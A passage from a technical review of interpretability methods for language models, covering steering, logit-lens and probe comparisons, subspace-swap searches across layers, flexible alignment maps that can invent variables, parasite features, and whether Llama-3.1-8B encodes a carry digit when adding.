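Such a sweep can be hard to interpret, as experiments on BAGEL show. This model has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, and both feed the same language layers. For each pathway, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* computed the direction from the average image activation to the average text activation. It then removed the component along that direction, rather than swapping it, while the model answered text-only questions. It compared the effects on spatial tasks, such as following movement instructions on a grid, with those on logic tasks.

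On the understanding pathway, a linear probe could tell whether a described walk ended ahead of the starting point or behind it, with a balanced accuracy of 79.5% (chance is 50%). But removing the single direction had no significant selective effect. Removing subspaces of one to 32 principal components never hurt spatial reasoning more than it hurt the control tasks. With 16 components removed, accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points on the spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the control tasks.

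This resembles the curve for *B*, but it doesn't show that the understanding pathway has no selective direction. On the generation pathway, removing the single direction hurt the spatial task 16.8 points more than the control task, yet the sweep over principal components was again unselective at every size, with control tasks falling by 56 to 74 points. The sweep therefore missed a selective direction that the researchers already knew about. Principal components follow the largest variation in the data, which may not be the variation that affects spatial answers. A DAS sweep trained on the model's outputs, with both Cause and Iso as goals, would be a fairer test.

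### When can the output layer read the answer?

Results also change with depth. A language model's output layer normalizes the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured the share of prompts for which this gives the right answer,

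$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v=t_i\Big\},$$

where $t_i$ is the correct next token. For comparison, Billa trained a nonlinear probe that first corrects the activation with a small network of 512 hidden units and then applies the same output layer.

Billa calls the difference between the two accuracies a probe gap, but it differs from the probe gap defined earlier because the linear accuracy comes from a single fixed readout that wasn't trained for the task. "Lens gap" is a clearer name.

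The main experiment used five families of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Billa also tested steering on each family. He took the average activation for prompts with one chosen answer (such as "November"), subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the other prompts' activations. He then measured how much the chosen answer's probability rose. The last column gives the rank correlation across layers between this rise and the accuracy of the logit lens.

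| Family | Example | Nonlinear probe passes 50% | Logit lens passes 10% | Correlation with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | layer 1 | layer 19 | 0.81 |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 = " | layer 11 | layer 21 | 0.72 |
| Word transformation | "The opposite of hot is" | layer 19 | layer 18 | 0.87 |
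| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | layer 20 | layer 17 | 0.87 |

Lens accuracy and steering effects both increase with depth, which accounts for part of the correlation. After controlling for layer, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and geography's fell to 0.37 and was no longer significant. Billa also compared 24 two-class concepts, such as Europe and Asia. A concept's best lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both are near zero. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 10%, it was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B and about 0.85 in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. The lens therefore seems useful for deciding where to steer.

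### Is the lens gap a nonlinear encoding?

Billa goes further and says that the layers between the two thresholds reflect "genuine nonlinear encoding". The evidence for this is much weaker.

One test replaces the logit lens with a tuned lens, which trains an affine map (a matrix and an offset) for each layer to predict the model's final output. With the tuned lens, answers became readable two to five layers earlier, and accuracy for geography at layer 22 rose from 26.0% to 69.8%. Anything an affine map recovers is linearly readable, so a nonlinear encoding can't explain this part of the gap. The rest doesn't necessarily come from a nonlinear encoding either, because Billa trained the tuned lens on general web text and not on these five families.

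Billa also trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate prompts with the chosen answer from the rest. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer, although steering in the early layers had no effect. This is only weak evidence that the information was linearly readable from the start, because the two groups were very unequal. The sequence family had 10 prompts with the chosen answer and 423 without it, so always guessing "other" would be 97.7% accurate. The same guess would be about 88% accurate for arithmetic and 90% for geography, so the classifier must have read something in those two families.

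The nonlinear probe must have learned some answers that the model doesn't give, because it reached 100% on geography, where the model answers only 60.1% of the prompts correctly. In the sequence family, the last word usually determines the next one, so a probe that can read "Wednesday" from layer 1 only has to learn that "Thursday" comes next. An affine map could learn the same lookup if the activations for different words were linearly independent. The nonlinear probe's early success therefore doesn't show that the model has worked out the answer by layer 1, or that it stores the answer nonlinearly.

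Billa's text and tables also conflict for two of the five families. The text puts the nonlinear probe above 70% for all five at layer 15, but in the tables it peaks at 64.7% for word transformations and 62.9% for analogies.

A lens gap can appear without a nonlinear probe. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) applied Billa's framework to a type of failure on medical questions but used a trained linear probe as the upper bound. The probe peaked at 81.5% and the logit lens at 58.6%. Since both readouts are linear, the gap of about 23 points must come from the difference between the probe's trained direction and the output layer's fixed directions.

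So the lens gap probably measures, at least in part, how poorly an activation lines up with the output layer. This would also explain why the gap predicts steering. An added vector travels through the later layers to the output, where it directly raises the scores of the tokens it points toward. A direction in an early layer may separate the prompts well without pointing toward the answer's token.

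A subspace swap doesn't need this alignment, because later layers can process the new value as they would the old one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Billa could read nothing with the lens for the first 70% to 80% of the layers, or until about layer 22 of 32. Feucht and colleagues swapped the starting month in the same model at layer 18 with over 95% success. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

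For Gemma, one could remove the nonlinear steps from Billa's correction network, retrain it on the same prompts and compare the two versions on held-out words. If the linear version did as well, a nonlinear encoding would not be needed to explain the gap.

Probe accuracy doesn't reliably show which layer is best to edit. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was almost exactly zero for speaker gender in the speech model Whisper. The probe was most accurate at layer index 9, while steering helped most at layer index 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were next to each other.

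### Searching layers and positions together

A transformer moves information between tokens, so a search over layers at only one position can miss the variable. Researchers usually search a grid of layers and positions instead. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for example, trained DAS separately for each candidate layer and token position, with one dimension for each binary variable.

The calendar questions show how much the result depends on the cell. The first two rows come from Engels and colleagues' work on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the last two from Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B. All three models have 32 layers.

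| Position | Layers | Edit to the starting day or month | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own token | early | works | later layers still read the value here |
| Its own token | after about 15 to 17 | has little effect | attention has already copied the value to the last token |
| Last token | 18, before the feedforward block | works over 95% of the time | the copy has arrived |
| Last token | 18, after the feedforward block | drops by about 80 points for months | the model has combined the value with the number of months |

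Someone who tested only the second or fourth row would see a linear search fail, even though the model stores the variable linearly elsewhere.

The form of the variable also changes across layers. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although swapping the answer already worked just after layer 18's feedforward block. The model first adds the numbers, so six months after August becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and only later turns 14 into February. When they patched the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Patching from month questions into addition prompts gave different numbers for sums such as 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A search for a circle of 12 months at layer 18 would have failed because the variable there was the sum rather than the month.

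The direction that encodes a variable can change between layers, so each layer needs its own search. Engels and colleagues found that a plane fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect at layer 6 (a logit difference of 0.03, where negative values favor the new answer). Another layer 8 plane, found with a sparse autoencoder, still worked at layer 6 (−2.32). In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a nonlinear probe trained on early layers was wrong 83.4% of the time on late ones, about as often as a linear probe. Neither probe transferred, but a nonlinear probe trained on the late layers might have succeeded, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that nonlinear probes can't recover the information.

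*Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a language model along a probe's direction at a single layer produced a change that was visible there but faded within a few layers, possibly because the model repaired it. Steering a range of layers did change the output.

Repeated failures may all come from the same mistake. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* first found no effect in Chameleon-30B across 19 combinations of layers and edit strengths. The researchers had estimated the direction without passing real images through the model. Using real images gave a new direction whose cosine similarity with one of the old ones was only about 0.56. Removing this new direction from layers 12 to 23 lowered accuracy by 33.6 points on the navigation task and by only 0.4 on the logic task.

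The opposite error is to trust the best cell too much. Testing 32 layers, 10 positions and eight subspace sizes takes 2,560 searches, and a few may score well by chance. The researcher should choose the cell using one set of inputs and report its score on another.

### What can one failing cell show?

The first thing to check is a full-state swap at the same layer and position, because a failed subspace swap isn't evidence about the encoding if later layers don't read the variable there. If the full-state swap works but subspace swaps fail at every reasonable size, while the same training procedure finds working subspaces at nearby layers and positions, the remaining explanations are a nonlinear encoding there, a variable the network hasn't yet separated from the inputs used to compute it, or a wrong guess about the algorithm.

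If a linear search succeeds just before and just after a layer but fails at the layer itself, that is evidence that the search missed the variable there, provided every path runs through that layer. In the BlueDot network, which meets this condition, linear probes read country on both sides of the layer at which they failed. The same pattern at one position of a transformer proves less, because information can reach later layers through other positions. Swapping the full state at all positions doesn't help, since it replaces everything the later layers receive and always produces the source's answer. It is more useful to train one subspace swap across all the positions of a layer together and score both Cause and Iso. If that fails too, the researcher can try a nonlinear alignment map, although a flexible enough map can make differences between layers disappear.

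## If a more flexible map succeeds, has a hidden variable been found?

When subspace swaps fail, a researcher can replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible alignment map and train it in the same way. If the new swaps produce a high IIA, the network may store the variable in a nonlinear form. But a flexible map can also produce a high IIA by computing the algorithm's answer itself and returning an activation that makes the network output that answer.

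### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then for any algorithm and any network that both solve a task, some map gives an IIA of 100%. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activation;
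- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron left over in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Many networks come close to meeting these conditions. The second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but it rarely does in practice.

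The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Suppose 27 + 15 is input 1 and 21 + 13 is input 2. The map turns any activation an input can produce into a vector with that input's number in every coordinate, so 27 + 15 becomes (1, 1, 1, …) and 21 + 13 becomes (2, 2, 2, …). (The proof works with any code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input.) We then treat the first coordinate as the carry and copy its value from the second input into the first, which gives (2, 1, 1, …).

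No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation the inverse map returns for it. The 2 identifies the source, whose carry is 0, and the 1s identify the base and therefore its digits. The carry and the digits determine the algorithm's answer, 32, so we choose an activation from which the network outputs 32. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to it leave the output the same, so infinitely many activations give 32, and we can assign a different one to each combination, which keeps the map invertible.

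Here the map does the algorithm's work, and the network only turns the resulting activation into "32", without ever having to compute a carry. Building such a map would require knowing every input and how the network responds to every activation, which the paper calls a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training could find it from a limited number of examples or that a trained map would work on new inputs.

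### Flexible maps on networks that haven't learned the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested whether training can find such maps. It used the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. The flexible map was a reversible residual network of up to 10 layers, which is exactly invertible by design.

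With linear maps, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes the two equalities and for the one that computes only the left. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer. The third layer may therefore store the equalities in nonlinear form. But the most flexible maps also exceeded 80% on the first layer of an untrained network, where chance is about 50%, so a high score is possible even when the network hasn't learned the variable.

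A second experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen themselves. The task combines three equalities, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in a formula that one can compute in two ways:

$$(a\wedge b)\vee(b\wedge c)=b\wedge(a\vee c).$$

They trained one network to store the two ANDs on the left in its second layer, and another to store $b$ and $a\vee c$. With linear maps, the correct algorithm had a perfect IIA at that layer in both networks, while the other algorithm had about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With flexible maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same, so the scores no longer showed which one the network used.

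Flexible maps failed on one equality-task algorithm that carries the first object's identity forward. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The network still kept some information about the object's identity, since 1.28 million inputs all gave different activations. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million stayed at or below 55% even on its training data. The second map probably lacked the capacity to memorize so many cases.

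The network also makes this identity hard to recover. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two equalities were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different equalities. Before the first layer, the ratio was only about two. A map of limited size can therefore still distinguish information that is easy to recover from information the network has almost erased, even though the theorem makes no such distinction.

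The researchers then tested Pythia language models of four sizes on indirect object identification. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But flexible maps had a near-perfect IIA on all four models before training, and also worked, though less well, on the two small models that still couldn't do the task after training.

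The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The untrained models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, and no map can fully make up for that. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network still gives its original wrong answer. The near-perfect scores are possible only because the base and source nearly always differ. Checking ordinary accuracy would expose these cases, but it wouldn't reveal a network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

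The test prompts in these experiments were new, but they contained names that had also appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names, the results for the largest model changed:

| Model and map | Same names in training and test | New names in test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, flexible map | near-perfect | fails |
| Trained, flexible map | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Trained, linear map | close to perfect | fairly high |

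The flexible map for the untrained model failed on new names, so it had apparently learned how to handle particular names. The map for the trained model did not fail on new names, which is evidence that training produced something the map could use. The paper's main text mentions the failure, but only the appendix shows that it is limited to the untrained model.

A failed flexible search doesn't prove much either. In one of five versions of this model trained from different random seeds, the flexible map failed even though the model had learned the task. The researchers suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. On an untrained model with 31 million parameters, the map's training loss stayed flat until about step 6,000 and then fell suddenly, so someone who stopped earlier would have reported a failure.

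### Parasite features

A linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table, but it can still create an apparent variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Suppose one direction in the activation separates the inputs into two classes, and an unrelated direction changes the output. A linear alignment map can read the class along the first direction and write along the second, so the class seems to control the output.

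For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

$$h'=h_b+(r\cdot h_s-r\cdot h_b)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction along which the map reads and $w$ is the direction along which it writes. In a rotation these are the same direction. A general linear map can make them different, as long as $r\cdot w=1$. If $u$ is the separating direction and $v$ is a steering direction perpendicular to it, the map can use $r=u$ and $w=u+\lambda v$, with $\lambda$ as large as necessary.

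For example, suppose the first coordinate holds the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the second holds its grammatical number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Later layers produce "is" when the second coordinate is below −0.5 and "are" when it is above 0.5, and gender does not affect the verb. The activation is then (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman". With $\lambda=1$, swapping from "woman" into "man" adds 2 × (1, 1) and gives (1, 1), so the network continues with "are". Swapping the other way gives (−1, −3), so it continues with "is". Someone who looked only at these two swaps might conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

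Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three conditions. The two classes must lie on opposite sides of zero along $u$, each more than $\delta_u$ away. Moving an activation beyond $\delta_v$ or $-\delta_v$ along $v$ must determine the output. The classes must also be compact enough compared with the distance between them. When the directions are perpendicular, this last condition means that some $\lambda$ satisfies

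$$\frac{M+\delta_v}{2\delta_u}<\lambda<\frac{G}{S}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest distance of any activation from zero along $v$, $G$ is the smallest distance of any activation from a steering threshold, and $S$ is the largest spread within a class along $u$. The left inequality ensures that a swap between classes always crosses the threshold, and the right one ensures that a swap within a class never does. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, but they can't be parallel.

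Rotations can also create parasite features, but only under stricter conditions, so restricting the search to subspace swaps makes parasites less likely without ruling them out. In the example, the best rotation swaps along the diagonal, which moves the second coordinate from −1 only to 0. The coordinate would reach +1 if gender were stored as −2 and +2. The theorem for rotations therefore requires $\delta_u>M+\delta_v$, along with a limit on the spread within each class.

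Both theorems also require the network's unedited answers to agree with the algorithm, a condition the paper doesn't list. Otherwise, swapping an input with itself gives the wrong answer, as with the untrained Pythia models. In the example, swapping "woman" into itself still gives "is".

### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues tried this rule on real language models. Under the rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, although every subject in the data was singular. The models don't follow this rule, so the researchers trained the map to leave the output unchanged when the base and source had the same gender. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, one of which they swapped. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 other pairs.

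In Pythia-1B, these swaps strongly shifted the odds toward the verb form that the rule predicts, more than rotations alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, they changed the odds by a factor of about 17 at the best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the more flexible map, with a factor of about 13 against 12. An ordinary swap of a single direction may therefore find parasites in practice as well as in theory. These figures don't show how often the wrong verb became the more likely one.

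To see how the swaps worked, the researchers examined the map's two coordinates at the layer in Pythia-1B where the effect was largest. For each point on a grid across the plane formed by these coordinates, they moved a random test sentence's activation there and measured how much the odds of a plural verb changed. Plotting the original sentences on the same plane shows which direction separates the inputs and which changes the output.

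For the gender rule, the separating and steering directions were perpendicular. Masculine and feminine sentences lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the verb hardly changed, and the regions that produced singular and plural verbs lay at opposite ends of the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms, and the two directions could line up. Sutter and colleagues also found the parasitic pattern for a proposed carry variable in arithmetic addition, where the hypothesized algorithm is much more plausible.

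The angle in such a plot can mislead, because a linear map can stretch one axis and change the angle. A more reliable sign is whether each class of inputs already lies in the region that produces its own output, since stretching doesn't affect this. A researcher can also swap along the separating direction alone. In the toy example, this turns (−1, −1) into (1, −1) and the verb stays singular, which shows that the effect came from the other direction. In a real network, however, a swap may have no effect because the separating direction was badly fitted, as with the unregularized probe for birth years.

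### The earlier dispute over illusions

Parasite features are closely related to the three-neuron example that critics of DAS devised. In that example, a diagonal swap connects a neuron that later layers ignore with one that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Makelov and colleagues called such results illusions because the swap uses the null space of the later layers, the directions in which changes don't affect those layers. Wu and colleagues replied that a network's real representation of a variable can lie partly in that null space. Suppose a network stores a number as $(x, x)$ and later layers read only the first coordinate. A swap along the diagonal correctly transfers $x$, even though its change to the second coordinate has no effect on those layers. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of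 evaluating swaps, and that they depend on how one defines causality. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, coauthored both the Makelov and Wu papers.

Wu and colleagues seem right that using the null space isn't enough to make a swap misleading. Sutter and colleagues object instead to the map joining two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. A parasite feature doesn't need a null space or a normally inactive direction. The gender direction may control pronouns elsewhere, and ordinary sentences vary along the number direction. On this account, the illusions are a special case of parasite features.

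Sutter and colleagues define "causally independent" directions only informally. They suggest that two directions qualify if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along one doesn't change the point at which the other switches the output. We know from English grammar that a subject's gender doesn't determine the verb's number. But when we don't know a task's algorithm, we may be running the swaps to find out whether two properties are related.

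### Comparisons with untrained networks and nonsense variables

The IIA on an untrained network shows what the map can achieve without any learned algorithm. If the trained network doesn't score clearly higher than the untrained one with the same kind of map and amount of data, its score isn't evidence that it computes the variable. This comparison would have raised doubts about the flexible maps for both the equality task and Pythia.

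A parasite feature could still pass this test. Training gives a language model directions that change its choice of verb, and an untrained model probably has no equally reliable ones. The parasite would therefore score higher in the trained model, as a real variable would. Models that have learned language but not the task, such as the two small Pythia models, are a stricter comparison.

Another control is to search for a variable that the network has no reason to use. Sutter and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant. Overall, the sentiment is". They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment meaning "positive" and food meaning "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On swaps between the two topics, the target answer became 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

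If a nonsense variable works about as well as the hypothesized one, the method can produce that level of success without a real variable. This control can detect both lookup tables and parasites, whereas control labels for probes detect only memorization. If the search for a nonsense variable fails, the hypothesized variable could still be a parasite, because the nonsense variable may have lacked a good separating direction. The control is better with several nonsense variables that have the same inputs and kinds of output as the hypothesized one.

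### Simpler maps and maps based on a mechanism

Limiting the map's complexity makes a lookup table harder to learn, but researchers haven't agreed on where to set the limit. This is the "dilemma" in the title of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A search limited to linear maps can't find a nonlinear encoding, while a search that allows every map always succeeds. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and never settled it.

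One partial solution is to compare maps of increasing complexity. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, while eight-layer maps had near-perfect IIA throughout. A small map that works on the trained network and fails on the untrained one is much better evidence of a hidden variable than a large map that works on both. The researchers lean toward a linear encoding because the linear maps' scores closely match the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they may have learned part of the task.

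Researchers can also derive the form of the map from a mechanism they have observed in the network. Csordás and colleagues did this with the onion edit, basing its shrinking scales on how the gates closed. Constraining the map this way makes it less likely to create a variable that the network doesn't have, and lets researchers predict which edits should work. But fitting the map's parameters to the output can still introduce errors, and the onion edit also succeeded on networks with linear codes. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of the mechanism, even when the edit scores highly.

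### Do the edited activations look natural?

A swap is harder to interpret if it creates an activation that the network never produces by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked for this in three common methods: adding the difference between two class means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the edited activations were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other.

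Some drift is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc with radius $r$. Swapping one coordinate between two points on its edge can produce a point well outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt2\,r$ from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Drift does not undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers, but it can be misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, in which natural inputs of class A activate only the first or the second unit. They then added the difference between the class means to two inputs of class B. Both outputs changed to A, as hypothesized, but for one of them only the third unit was active, and natural inputs of either class never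 activate that unit.

To reduce drift, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the alignment map. For each swap, they average the natural activations from inputs with the variable values that the edited activation should have, then penalize the edited activation's distance from that average. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the drift without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with two known variables, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the drift from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% in both cases. Training this way also gave better results when they trained the map on one group of classes and tested it on another.

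The choice of natural activations for the comparison matters. In the toy example with gender and number, swapping from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), which is a natural activation, but for the plural subject "women". The result should instead be compared with "woman", at (1, −1), because the swap was supposed to change only the gender. A penalty based on that comparison would oppose the parasite, since the network gives a singular verb at (1, −1).

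Even then, a lookup table can go undetected. For the swap that should give 32, the inverse map could return an activation very close to the natural one for 20 + 12. The edited activation would look normal and the network would process it normally, but the map would still have computed the answer. Grant and colleagues warn that less drift doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful drift from harmless drift.

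### Does success on new inputs restore meaning?

Defenders of causal abstraction argue that a flexible map's success is meaningful if the map generalizes. A lookup table contains no entries for inputs its maker has never seen, so a map that works on new inputs must rely on some regularity in how the network represents them. Sutter and colleagues list Geiger, Harding and Icard, as well as Potts, among the researchers who emphasize robustness and generalization. The critics largely agree, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also concludes that generalization should play a crucial role. The best evidence is its test with new names, which distinguished a trained model from an untrained one when the ordinary test could not.

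It matters what counts as new, though. The maps for untrained models worked on unseen sentences and failed only when the names were also new. The corresponding test for the carry would withhold some digits or pairs of digits from training, not just some sums. Grant and colleagues add that the context should vary, because an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the output in another. They also note that nobody can test every context.

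Success on new inputs is much weaker evidence against parasite features. In the sentiment experiment, the map still made the topic control the answer when tested on nouns and adjectives that didn't appear in training. The map itself supplied the connection between two directions in the model, and it generalized because both directions do. Llama represents new food words much like the old ones, and the steering direction affects the answer whichever word comes before it.

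## Is the carry digit in addition a variable that linear search missed?

Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet searches for a linear subspace that holds the carry have failed. Sutter and colleagues trained a slightly more flexible map that seemed to find the carry, but they concluded that it had found a parasite feature. This makes the carry a good case for comparing the possible reasons a linear search fails.

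### The algorithm and the swaps

The hypothesis that Llama uses a carry comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare methods for finding causal variables in language models. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the units digits of the two numbers and $a_{10}$ and $b_{10}$ their tens digits. The algorithm computes

$$c=\mathbf 1\{a_1+b_1\ge 10\},\qquad u=(a_1+b_1)\bmod 10,\qquad t=a_{10}+b_{10}+c,$$

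and answers with $t$ followed by $u$. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the units add up to 11, so $c=1$, $u=1$ and $t=9$, which gives 91. Now take 18 + 11 as the source, which has no carry. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should lower $t$ to 8 and leave $u$ alone, so the model should answer 81. Similarly, swapping the carry of 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82.

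The benchmark tests every layer at two positions, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. It reports that Llama is 96% accurate on addition, while Sutter and colleagues measured 99.1%. At either accuracy, the model's own mistakes can explain only a small share of the failed swaps.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. The table gives the IIA for the carry, averaged over layers and sets of input pairs, with the best layer in brackets.

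| What the edit swaps | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 54% (65%) | 31% (35%) |
| Selected neurons | 47% (58%) | 33% (43%) |
| Selected principal components | 37% (56%) | 32% (44%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38% (55%) | 32% (44%) |
| The full state | 35% (45%) | 29% (35%) |
| Subspace found by DAS with an added nonlinearity | 53% (65%) | not submitted |

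It is hard to say how bad 65% is, because an edit that does nothing is still right on every pair where the base and source have the same carry. If all the digits are random, a carry occurs 45% of the time, so the two inputs agree in $0.45^2+0.55^2=50.5\%$ of pairs. On pairs chosen to differ in the carry, the same edit scores zero. An average over both kinds of pairs therefore doesn't show how often a swap changed the carry.

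The low full-state scores don't show that the researchers searched the wrong sites, either. A full-state swap transfers the source's digits as well as its carry, so a swap at a site that determines the answer makes the model output 29, which counts as a failure here. Testing the site would require counting how often the model outputs the source's answer.

### Did nonlinear methods do better?

One team entered two nonlinear variants of DAS in the competition's causal-variable track. The larger variant adds a small neural network to the step that combines features from the base and the source. The simpler one only passes the features through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. On the city attributes from RAVEL, both raised Llama's average IIA by 8 to 12 points over standard DAS. For the carry, the team submitted only the tanh variant, and it did no better than DAS.

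These results are weak evidence for a nonlinear code. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, the added network is used only during training. If so, the final swap is still a swap of a linear subspace, and the nonlinearity only helped training find it.

A tanh that acts on each rotated coordinate separately can't help us find a variable that is encoded nonlinearly. If we apply tanh to a coordinate, swap it and then undo the tanh, we get the same activation as swapping the original coordinate. In the toy network that stores two bits on one axis, the map that worked had to split a single coordinate into its sign and its size.

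Because flexible maps can invent variables, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues ask for more controls even on the tasks where the nonlinear variants did well.

### Was there a technical problem with the search?

Poor training could explain the failure, since Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings. But the addition task has 34,400 training examples, and with only 110 examples of multiple-choice questions, DAS found the variable for the answer token in Llama with an average IIA of 94%. Sutter and colleagues trained their own one-dimensional rotations for the carry, with 20 passes over 34,400 pairs, and could not align the variable reliably either. One dimension should be enough if the network encodes a yes-or-no variable linearly.

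Using DAS on prompts of the form "a+b=", Feucht and colleagues found subspaces for other variables in Llama's addition: the numbers being added and their sum. Poor training is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a wider search over settings could still show otherwise.

Redundant copies of the carry digit are no better an explanation if they are all in the same activation. They can make an edit along a probe's direction fail, but DAS trains on the model's output, so it can find a direction that changes all the copies at once. Copies at different tokens would be a bigger problem, because a swap at one token leaves the copies at other tokens in place.

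The choice of layer and token remains to be considered. Feucht and colleagues found that the model goes through much the same steps in plain addition as in the calendar questions, with the feedforward block of layer 18 combining the two numbers at the last token.

So the activations at the last token are unlikely to hold a separate carry. Before the block, the activation holds the two numbers, from which the model could still compute a carry. After the block, it holds the sum, which already includes any carry. The block could compute a carry in its hidden neurons and use it immediately, without writing it to the activation that passes between layers. A search of those activations would then miss the carry at every layer, even if the hidden neurons encoded it linearly.

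### How Llama adds

A different algorithm might not need a carry. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the sum from the activation at the last token, and found that Llama represents it on several circles, known as Fourier features. On a circle with period $T$, numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a point, just as dates a week apart share a weekday. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

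Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. The table shows where 27, 64 and their sum fall on each circle, counted in steps from zero. The last column shows where the answer would have to be if we removed the carry.

| Period | 27 | 64 | Sum, 91 | Sum without the carry, 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
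| 50 | 27 | 14 | 41 | 31 |
| 100 | 27 | 64 | 91 | 81 |

On the circle with period 10, seven steps plus four more go once around and end at 1, the units digit. A person would carry the full turn to the tens column, but this circle doesn't record it. The circle with period 100 gives 91 directly, so the tens digit is correct without a separate carry.

Feucht and colleagues traced this computation to 28 neurons in layer 18's feedforward block, about 0.2% of the total. These neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. Moving the activation to another number's position on the circles shifted the model's answer toward that number in both plain addition and calendar questions.

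When the researchers patched the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model became more likely to answer 114 as well as 14. That error also fits this account, because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle.

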